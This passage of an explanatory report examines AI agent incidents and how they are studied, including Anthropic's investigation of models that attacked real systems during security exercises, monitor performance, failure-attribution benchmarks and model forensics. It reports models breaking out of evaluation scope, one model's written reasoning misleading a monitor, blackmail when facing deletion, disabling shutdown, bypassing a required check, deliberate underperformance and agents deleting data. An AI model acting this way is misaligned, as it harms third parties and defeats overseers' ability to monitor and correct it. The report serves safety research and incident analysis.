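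Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to security. A first stage selected the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. If Claude had wrongly flagged even one in a thousand, people would have had about 9,200 transcripts to read.

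The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that such incidents were not common, but weaker evidence that there were only four. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four known ones (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05), and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search.

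### Would the monitors have caught it?

Anthropic also ran several monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents. It reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. These monitors check for attempts to probe or leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When they detect either, they block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic built them in response to the incidents, so they should be expected to catch those same incidents. It gives no figure for how often they succeed.

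The classifiers that screen customers' use of Claude for hacking would have blocked all three runs, but they reacted to the opening instructions, which described an attack exercise, before the models had done anything outside that exercise. A monitor that blocks every security test cannot tell assigned work from a deviation. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during such tests because they flag so much.

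Auto mode, a feature of the coding tool Claude Code, checks proposed actions one at a time. It would have blocked 66% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5, 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, and only 7% of those by the internal research model. A 7% rate is better for raising an alarm than for preventing harm. If each action had an independent 7% chance of being blocked, auto mode would have a 97% chance of blocking at least one action in a run of 50, but on average it would let 93% of them through.

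Anthropic suggests the rate was low because the run looked much like a normal exercise, and auto mode had instructions not to block an exercise's intended activities. The prompts in these incidents never specified which systems were in scope, so a monitor had no boundary to check the actions against. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt and to give the same list to the monitor.

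The most worrying result comes from an offline monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this mistaken account. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. (Whether Mythos 5 really believed what it wrote is a separate question.)

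However, removing the reasoning does not work in every case. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had done, and its actions alone did not trigger a flag. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and responding to an alarm from either, would have caught all three incidents. It would also raise more false alarms, on nearly 2% of actions if each version independently had a false alarm rate of 1%. OpenAI's confidence in its own reasoning monitor may not be justified for a model like Mythos 5, because OpenAI's agents described their activities much more accurately than Mythos 5 did.

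### Responding in time

How soon an alarm must come depends on how quickly the harm happens. The attack on Hugging Face took days, so paging someone within 30 minutes would have left plenty of time to stop it. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database with a single request, so only a check before that request would have helped. An alarm at any time before the supplier shipped the order of 400 cases would probably have been soon enough.

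If the agent has not yet done anything irreversible, the harness can also respond without involving a person. Dubey took 55 runs that had ended in a wrong answer and restarted each from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. Restarting alone fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check it had failed fixed 45%, and adding the details of the error, often including the correct total, did no better (36%). Across all 120 runs in the test, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run.

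The checks raised no false alarms, so no correct run was spoiled. A monitor that flagged 17% of good runs would have sent many correct answers back for revision. Retrying did little when a tool was broken, because the agent received the same bad result again. In those cases it was more useful to end the run early, and a check for loops stopped stuck agents after 10 steps instead of 30.

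## Locating the cause within a run

Dubey's restarted agents recovered more often when they knew which check they had failed. People who investigate a bad outcome similarly need to know what in the run caused it and what to change to prevent another. The trace records only what happened and in what order, but a claim about causes also concerns what would have happened if some part of the run had been different.

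### The "but for" test

Under the "but for" test, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Legal causation builds on this test and adds further rules. In the order for 400 cases, the agent's switch of supplier and the new supplier's change from units to cases both pass, because if either had not happened, the retailer would have received 400 single units. The entry of 400 also passes, because an entry of 34 would have produced about the right order. The lack of a limit on quantity passes too.

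The test therefore lists causes without ranking them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to identify a single cause, but less so for an engineer, because changing any one item on the list would have prevented the bad order, and the retailer can pick the cheapest change. The list also includes facts that nobody would blame, such as the retailer's decision to stock the item.

The answer also depends on which alternative the event is compared with. If the agent had typed 300 instead of 400, the retailer would have received 3,600 units, which is still far too many. The claim that typing 400 caused the surplus is clear only if it specifies the alternative, such as typing 34.

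### Two orders and one warehouse

Suppose a warehouse has room for 1,000 more units, and two purchasing agents working for different departments each order 1,200. The warehouse overflows, and either order alone would have overfilled it. Neither order is therefore a but-for cause, even though the overflow came from the orders.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) deals with such cases by allowing a second hypothetical change. It uses a causal model, which is a list of variables and a rule for how each depends on the others. Here the variables are whether each agent ordered and whether the warehouse overflowed, and the rule is that it overflows if either agent orders. An event is an "actual cause" if the outcome depends on it under some suitable change to the other variables. If the second agent had not ordered, the overflow would have depended on the first order, so the first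 order is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second.

Without a restriction, this would turn far too many events into causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore require that, with the event in place, the outcome still occurs under the hypothetical change, even if other variables return to their actual values. Suppose the ordering system accepts a first order on Monday and rejects a second on Tuesday because the warehouse is full. The first order fails the but-for test, because without it the system would have accepted the second. But with the rejection held fixed, removing the first order leaves space in the warehouse, so the first order is an actual cause. The second is not, because it could have caused an overflow only if the system had accepted it.

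Agents probably create many cases like this, because they try another method when one fails. If the PocketOS agent had not found the key it used to delete the database, it might have found a different one. Finding the key it did use would then fail the but-for test, but it would still be an actual cause of the deletion.

Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that one may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under the revision, the two warehouse orders together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Each order is at least part of the cause under either version, so the difference matters little here, but the definition is evidently not settled.

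### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how much an actual cause mattered. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause makes a difference. A but-for cause needs no other changes, so its degree is 1. Each warehouse order needs one other change, so its degree is 1/2. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch, making it 6–5, before a single vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. This degree measures causation and is not a moral judgment. Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, and it also depends on what the party knew.

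The main objection to both accounts is that their results depend on the chosen model. Suppose both purchasing agents were following the same instruction from head office to stock up before the holidays. If the model includes that instruction, it is a but-for cause with degree 1, but if the model leaves it out, the highest degree of any cause is 1/2. Neither model contains a false statement. Halpern and Pearl accept that causation is relative to a model and expect people to argue about which model is appropriate. That is reasonable, but it means that an investigator's choice of variables largely determines which cause the analysis identifies.

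Omissions cause a related difficulty. If the warehouse manager had cancelled one order in time and the other had never arrived, the overflow would not have happened. But the same is true of a hacker who could have cancelled that order and didn't. The equations are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires information about what is normal or expected, which Halpern and Hitchcock added in later work.

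The degree also counts changes without weighing them, so one wildly improbable change costs the same as one trivial change. And the degrees are not shares of anything. In the 11–0 vote they add up to 11/6. An alternative from game theory, the Shapley value, averages how much each party adds over every order in which the parties could join, and its shares always add up to the total effect. The two measures can differ a lot:

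| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Two orders, either enough to overfill the warehouse | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Two events, both needed for the outcome | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |
| 6–5 vote, for each voter on the winning side | 1 each | 1/6 each |

The degree of responsibility measures how close an event came to making the difference by itself, while the Shapley value divides credit or blame for a result.

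Both become very small in large groups. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If any one of them could have completed it alone, each would have a degree of 1/700, regardless of how much it did. An agent's degree may therefore be low only because many others were doing the same thing.

### Finding the step automatically

Engineers usually diagnose a failed run by reading its trace rather than by drawing a causal model. Reading traces is slow, so researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, which means identifying which step caused the failure and, in multi-agent systems, which agent. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling its 184 failed runs and were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels.

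Who&When defines a decisive error with a version of the but-for test. A mistaken action is decisive if replacing it with a correct one, while keeping the earlier steps unchanged and adjusting the later steps to follow on correctly, makes the run succeed. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts.

The runs come from 127 systems. One is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and a program assembled the other 126 teams to suit particular questions. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a language model find the error:

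- **All at once.** The model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and stops when it sees a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model picks the half of the trace that contains the mistake, then half of that half, until one step remains.

With GPT-4o, reading everything at once was best at finding the right agent (53.5%), but it found the right step only about 9% of the time. The step-by-step method had the best score for finding the step, 14.2%, which is barely better than picking one at random (about 12%). In the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

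These scores require an exact match, which is stricter than an engineer needs. On the Magentic-One runs, reading the whole run at once came within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time. That would save some reading in a run of 100 steps.

### What has improved since

Labelled examples were scarce, and *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced more than 2,000 from failed and successful runs. For failed runs, it used counterfactual replay. A language model that was given the right answer proposed a small correction to the first step, and the system reran everything after it. If the run still failed, the model moved on to the second step, and so on until a rerun succeeded. For successful runs, the system corrupted one step and checked that the run then failed.

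They trained a small model on these examples. It found the right step in 20.7% of the Magentic-One runs and in 37–43% of the generated teams' runs, depending on whether it saw the correct answer to the task. This was impressive for its size, but Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better on the generated teams' runs when neither model saw the answer.

Missing information is another obstacle. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it read, so an investigator often cannot tell whether an agent made a mistake or the mistake was already in its input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's runs. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full inputs, tool records and system settings. Their best method for reading traces found the right step 30% of the time with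 full traces, compared with 17% with outputs only. A deployer that wants to explain failures should therefore keep the text each model received as well as its replies.

Later steps can also look worse than the original mistake. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, give the example of a plausible but wrong tool argument that leads to error messages and failed retries. A method that scores each step separately will tend to pick one of the retries as the cause. Their remedy passes some of the suspicion about a later step back to the earlier steps it drew on.

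*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) checks each step of a run against constraints it generates from the tools' documentation, any written policy and the run so far. In one run, an assistant told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that the number must match the tool's response, recounted the options, and recorded the mismatch. A language model then picks the critical step using the trace and the list of violations.

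On 170 failed runs, AgentRx's best step accuracy ranged from 36% on Magentic-One to 83% on Flash, a system for diagnosing cloud incidents. The Flash score is high mostly because the runs are short. A typical run has three steps, and the same model scored 80% on Flash without any constraints. The constraints helped more in customer service, where accuracy rose from 30% to 43%. They can also mislead, as in one run where the real error was assuming that a file had downloaded, but the list of violations drew attention to a safety block that came much later.

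Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, test how well language models find the step that caused an error. They use 693 runs that end in a plausible answer, of which 443 are wrong. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of the wrong runs. Errors in using tools were the hardest to locate, and five leading commercial models found an average of 11.6% of them. Liu and colleagues made the benchmark difficult on purpose by leaving out every run on which four language models agreed.

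Newer models are much better at finding the step that caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of recent models on Who&When runs with no special method. On the Magentic-One runs, five leading models found the right step 25–39% of the time, compared with at most 9% for the three original methods with GPT-4o. Specialised methods still help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DuoTrace, which picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps and passes them, with their neighbours, to another attribution method. Combined with a method called CORRECT, it found the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 50.0% of the time across all of Who&When. On the Magentic-One runs alone, the best step score in the same tests was 41.4%,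 from FAMAS, a 2025 method that reruns a failed task repeatedly and compares the runs to find suspicious actions.

| Benchmark | Best step accuracy | How |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated teams | 58.7% | CORRECT with DuoTrace |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 41.4% | FAMAS, which compares repeated reruns |
| TraceElephant, all 220 runs | 33.3% | An agent that could rerun the system and knew the right answer |
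| AgentRx | 36–83%, depending on the system | GPT-5 with generated constraints |
| AgentHallu | 41.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Small differences between these scores mean little. Claude Opus 4.8, with no special method, scored 39.3% on Magentic-One. That appears to be 11 of 28 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 58%, so it may be better or worse than FAMAS. The choice of model also matters a lot. CORRECT scored 51.6% on the generated teams in the DuoTrace tests, but only 15.3% when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. Methods have improved since the first Who&When results, but on long runs by hand-built systems, even the best ones name the wrong step more often than the right one.

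### Is there one decisive step?

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct answer, but many runs contain several errors. Barke and colleagues marked 295 errors in 44 Magentic-One runs, nearly seven per run, and 68% of the runs had at least two. If two of the errors would each have ruined the run, correcting only one would not save it, just as cancelling one of the warehouse orders would not have prevented the overflow. Under the formal definition in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a failure has a decisive step only if some single correction would have rescued the run, so some failures have none.

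Who&When avoids the problem by also correcting the later steps and then picking the earliest error. This always favours the start of the run. Picking the earliest error is a convention rather than a finding about the run, though it is a sensible one for someone deciding where to begin repairs.

Other benchmarks use different conventions. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Who&When would pick the invention, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues pick the failed check, because they look for the point at which failure became inevitable, and the system could still have recovered until then. The AgentRx team looks for the first error that the system never recovers from, and disputes one of Who&When's labels for a similar reason. In that run, the system got past the labelled mistake by switching to another agent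 and failed only after a later error about a file.

In an even more awkward case from *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a travel-planning agent recorded several places to stay in a single output, at steps 73 to 77, and treated each nightly price as the total for two nights. The human label is step 73, where the error first appears. But the system finally chose the property from step 74, so correcting step 73 alone would have left that property's price wrong.

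At least three steps could be considered the cause of the order for 400 cases. Switching supplier was the earliest step whose reversal would have prevented the surplus, but it was not a mistake. Entering 400 was the earliest mistake. Confirming the order at $48,000 was the last chance to avoid the surplus. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that attribution methods return a set of plausible steps, with a reason for each. That would suit this case much better than a single step number, although it makes methods harder to score.

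### What a rerun can show

Rerunning an agent with one thing changed is an imperfect but-for test, because the agent's outputs are random and a rerun may succeed by luck. Suppose the real error is at step 10, and any rerun has a 20% chance of success whatever the correction. A search that starts at step 1, makes one rerun per step and stops at the first success has an 87% chance of stopping before step 10 (1 − 0.8^9). AgenTracer's published procedure searches this way, so some of its labels probably name a step before the real error.

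The solution is to compare success rates over many reruns with and without the correction. Reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 40% one takes about 100 reruns of each kind, so testing every step of a 50-step run would take thousands of reruns. Planted faults need the same comparison, because a run that fails after a planted fault might have failed without it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark of 275 runs that pairs faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same input.

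In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) accounts for randomness by returning to a step, letting the same model decide again, and running the agent forward many times to measure how often the outcome is bad. This makes early steps look more important than they are. Suppose the purchasing agent misreads the order form 40% of the time, and nothing it does earlier affects this. A rerun from any earlier step still ends well 60% of the time, because the agent reads the form again. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome, which here is the entry on the form.

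This rule finds the last point at which the agent might have avoided the failure, which may not be where the trouble began. It also misses errors the agent makes consistently. If the agent misreads the form every time, letting it decide again at the form changes nothing, and the method would pick the choice of supplier instead. Shah's program can also force a different action, which would reveal the error, but someone first has to think of the right action to try.

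Shah also uses Shapley values for failures that occur only when two errors combine. In a simulated run with two such errors and one irrelevant step, the program assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the errors and about 0 to the irrelevant step, close to the correct answer. The tests used artificial examples with known causes and simulated tools, so they show that the arithmetic works but not how well the method works on real failures.

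Hosted models can give different answers to the same input even with random word choice switched off, because the provider processes requests in varying batches, which changes the rounding errors. Investigators can get exactly repeatable output from a model on their own machine, but most commercial agents do not use a model run this way.

External services are a harder problem. If an investigator reruns the purchasing agent against the live supplier, the page may have changed again, and the agent may buy another 400 cases. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and can record calls and alter the responses. Replaying recorded responses avoids repeat purchases, but no recording exists if the agent does something new, such as opening a page it did not open the first time.

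The investigator can build a simulated supplier instead, but whoever builds it has to know which details matter. If its form takes quantities in units, as the retailer had always assumed, the agent will enter 400, the simulation will ship 400 units, and the failure will not recur.

Even when reruns are possible, they may help only modestly. Chen and colleagues supplied a working copy of each system with their benchmark. Letting an agent test its suspicions by rerunning the system raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more runs out of 220. (Developers also use reruns to infer what a model knew, which is a separate question.)

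### The step and the design

Every method described so far identifies a step in the agent's run, but the decision that made the failure likely may not be one of those steps. The retailer never limited the quantity of an order, and the trace doesn't record that omission. An investigator who considers only the agent's steps will identify the entry of 400 as the cause, and may conclude that the retailer needs a better model.

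Some of the labels in AgentRx already identify causes outside the agent. In 13 of its 39 failed customer-service runs, the critical failure was that the agent lacked information about what the user wanted. In six of the 42 Flash runs, the critical failure was a fault in a service the agent relied on. Huo and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 traces from multi-agent systems, which found that poor coordination and flawed system design do as much harm as errors by individual models.

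Design causes are easier to see across many runs than within one. If 20 runs in 1,000 fail, each at a different step, attributing each failure to a step gives 20 separate answers. If adding an approval rule cuts the failures to two, the missing rule was a cause of most of them. Attribution methods may be more useful for finding design causes than their accuracy on single runs suggests. In the Who&When tests, all three methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent made the most decisive errors overall, although they were usually wrong about the step.

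A step-level analysis of the Hugging Face attack might trace it to the first request for help that an agent posted on OpenAI's message board on 8 July. But that board replaced one that OpenAI had erased, so if that agent had not posted, another probably would have. Some conditions lasted from one board to the next, such as the impossible tasks and the shared service where agents could leave messages. These conditions explain the attack better than any single post does.

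## Telling a mistake from a knowing violation

Even when engineers know which step caused a failure, the right remedy may depend on why the agent took that step. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such cases, gives the example of an agent that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the agent was only trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive safeguards.

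The essay calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It defines a mistake as an action that an AI system takes without realising that it causes harm, and misalignment as an action that the system takes knowing that it goes against the user's intent. Kenton and colleagues use "misalignment" for any harm that stems from a fault by the designers, so "knowing violation" is a clearer name for the essay's second category.

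Some actions fit neither definition. The purchasing agent made a mistake if it never noticed that the new supplier sold by the case. But suppose it noticed the word "case", thought there was a 10% chance that it mattered, and placed the order without checking. It would have known of the risk without knowing that the order was wrong. Much of what Anthropic found when it investigated its own incidents in 2026 was of this kind.

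### One action, several possible motives

A trace records what an agent did, but more than one motive could usually explain it. The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a less alarming explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of test runs in which it faced deletion. The prompt had told the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When researchers removed this instruction, the rate fell to 18%. Another team found that sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail.

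In another case, models solving maths problems disabled their shutdown mechanism, although they had been instructed to allow shutdown. They stopped doing this once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems. Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers planted false and defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones. It had apparently taken the planted text for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore.

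Some of these explanations are more reassuring than others. The shutdown case is convincing because the behaviour disappeared once the instructions no longer conflicted. The blackmail result shows that one sentence in the prompt provoked most of the blackmail, but it doesn't show that the model thought blackmail was acceptable, and the blackmail still happened in 18% of runs. The list also includes overly aggressive actions by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic traced to an excessive drive to complete the user's task. That drive is a motive, and a model that has it could still know that the user would object. Anthropic has since cited actions by the same model as an early example of recklessness.

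The essay collects the ten cases to show that ordinary explanations exist, so they are not a random sample. They are a good reason to look for such an explanation, but they don't show how often one is correct. Researchers also disagree about individual cases. *Why did my model do that*, by Aditya and Gerson, concluded that ambiguous instructions fully explained why two models, including OpenAI's o3, deliberately underperformed on a test. In a comment, another researcher strongly disagreed about o3, citing more detailed experiments that had also varied the consequences of the model's choices.

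An agent can have several motives at once. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve an email seeking investment for a company whose files revealed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle, for example by adding a warning to the email. It never did so when the researchers replaced the revealing file with a mundane one. Removing only the ethical concerns cut the rate to 35%, the largest effect of any single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several concerns together.

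The model was also much more likely to disclose the problem to the company's board (88%) than to a regulator (23%) or to landlords (11%), so ethics was probably not its only motive. Its justifications were a poor guide to these effects, because it cited many motives and the ethical concerns that mattered most were not the ones it cited most often.

### Kimi K2 Thinking takes a shortcut

Several motives can produce the same action, so investigators have to work out what else each motive would lead the agent to do, and then test for that. In the research paper *Model Incrimination*, researchers read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then change its environment to test them. They have no record of the model's true motive to check their conclusions against, so they rely on agreement among independent experiments.

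In one investigation, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, to add an automatic check to a software library. The check looks for type errors, such as text where the program expects a number, and blocks anyone from saving a change to the project while errors remain. The library already had many type errors, so the check blocked the model's own change. The model could fix all the errors or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

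The model's reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, so one hypothesis was that it preferred to avoid effort. If so, it should take the shortcut less often with fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced their number. A rival hypothesis was that the model had misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone. In that case, it should sometimes recommend leaving them when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the shortcut was deliberate.

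The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They predicted that a model that knew this would try to hide the shortcut. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, with a narrow option that would miss the shortcut and a broad one that would reveal it. They found no sign that the model chose the narrow option more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors.

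This null result could mean that the model suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or was willing to break an instruction but not to conceal it. People often break rules openly, so a lack of concealment does not rule out a knowing violation. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that a knowing violation is as likely as not, and that a model unaware of doing wrong would never hide anything. If a model that knew would hide the shortcut 80% of the time, finding no concealment lowers the probability of a knowing violation from 50% to about 17% (0.2/1.2). If it would hide the shortcut only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 47% (0.9/1.9). Nobody knows which rate of concealment is closer to Kimi's.

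The essay concludes that the laziness was real and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment, but adds that this could easily be wrong. The third-person answers are arguably evidence of misalignment. They were meant to rule out confusion, but they also show that the model could recognise what the user wanted, which is one requirement for a knowing violation.

### Anthropic's first diagnosis

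The same question arose in Anthropic's four incidents, which had real victims. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside firm. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts set no limits on which systems to attack and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

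| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine after trying to abandon the task | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a real company's systems and took user data | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the system stopped responding |
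| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated third party's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers the three incidents the company knew about at the time. Anthropic judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been given a false description of their surroundings, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to believe it. Such exercises often include realistic details, so these details are not clear evidence that a target is real. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, the internal research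 model, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

The July account included some details unfavourable to the models. It reported that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising a real system, and that Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but had then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic still stated as fact what the models believed, and the press repeated this. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

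On 9 September, Anthropic revised its diagnosis and identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It found no sign that the models had hidden anything or pursued goals other than the assigned task. Neither biased reasoning nor recklessness requires a model to know that it is doing wrong, so Anthropic's use of "misalignment" is broader than the essay's.

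### Ways to test what a model believed

The simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning, but this does not include everything that influences the model. Investigators can also cut off a transcript partway through, insert a question, and have the model answer it, which sometimes reveals things the model had not mentioned. But the answers depend on the wording of the question. "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

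Rerunning an edited transcript measures how often the model still takes the harmful action, so the result does not rely on the model's account of itself. However, the edits and simulated tool results cannot reproduce the original environment perfectly, and misbehaviour already in the transcript may lead the model to misbehave again.

Interpretability tools examine the model's internal activity instead of its text. One of Anthropic's tools describes that activity in ordinary language, but the description can include false details. Another measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a given word, such as "perhaps", but a score for a single word is hard to interpret.

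Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is debatable here, since both depend on the model's own account, and relying on that account misled Anthropic in July. Edited reruns probably deserve more weight as evidence of what a model believed, especially when they compare the same point in a run with and without one change. Errors by the language models that Anthropic used to classify most of the outputs also affect these comparisons less.

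### Claude Mythos 5

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the preceding text, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probably real. During the run, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In another 72%, its reasoning treated the output as part of the simulation, and in the remaining 27% it ignored whether the output was real.

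Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. The fresh copies had to answer the question, while the model in the run could ignore it. They also didn't have the prompt, which said that everything was simulated. It was reasonable to give that statement some weight, but less as contrary evidence accumulated. Suppose the prompt justified 99% confidence in a simulation, and each new piece of evidence was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent pieces would shift the odds by a factor of 1,024 (2^10), from 99 to 1 against a real internet to about 10 to 1 in favour. Each piece would be less informative if the simulation were a near-perfect replica, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in one.

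The model's stated view moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this in about 88% of answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the figure had dropped to about 15%. It fell to almost zero after the harness first compacted the record, and stayed there while the model published the malicious package. After the second compaction, it jumped to about 40%. Compaction adds no evidence about the outside world, so the answers evidently depended heavily on how the record described the situation.

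The model's answers to other follow-up questions also cast doubt on its stated confidence. It normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but this rose to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%.

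The edited reruns are more informative because they show whether evidence changed the model's actions as well as its words. Just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. With those signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without them. Adding signs of a simulation made no clear difference to its actions either. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at the real repository or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

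When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. This counts against the harshest interpretation, that the model did not care whether it attacked real systems. A better interpretation is that it cared enough to stop when the text was unambiguous, but treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue. The added line might also have lost its effect over a longer run, as the scope reminder did within three turns.

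Interpretability added only weak evidence. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model's text described its surroundings as simulated, the description tool interpreted the model's internal activity as a sign that the surroundings were real. Signals associated with words such as "probably" were also slightly more common than in a comparison set (11.6% against 8.2%). In 4% of follow-up answers that denied any harm, the tool described the model as rationalising. Anthropic points out that those descriptions have a harmless interpretation. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may refer only to that text.

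### Opus 4.7 and the internal research model

Claude Opus 4.7 was instead wrong about whether it had authorisation. When asked follow-up questions, it said its target was a real operating company 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. It usually reasoned that the company must be taking part because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's and it was reachable from the exercise. This explains why, in Anthropic's reruns, a notice denying permission held the model back but evidence that the company was real did not.

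That pattern fits a mistake about permission better than a knowing violation, but the mistake was careless. The model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model agreed every time that its actions were not permitted. This shows that it could have worked out the answer, but not that it had done so earlier, because the question largely gave the answer away and a model may agree with a leading question whatever it had previously represented.

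The internal research model took more care. After the exercise shut down its target, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. Some of the evidence was mixed, since a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and when Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Like Mythos 5, it read the evidence with a bias, treating 31% of it as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy judged 66% of it that way. But when Anthropic asked about this, the model always admitted at least some bias, and in 28% of answers it concluded that the internet was real after all.

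The model later recognised a real company's name and stopped, which had reassured Anthropic in July. This looked much less reassuring after reruns from the same point, in which the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about 68% of runs would have stopped within 200 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, most runs might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

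However, the model's belief about whether the company was real clearly affected its actions. It never backed off when Anthropic changed the company's name to a fictitious one, and always did when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. But it had trouble reaching that conclusion by itself. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it then carried on, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

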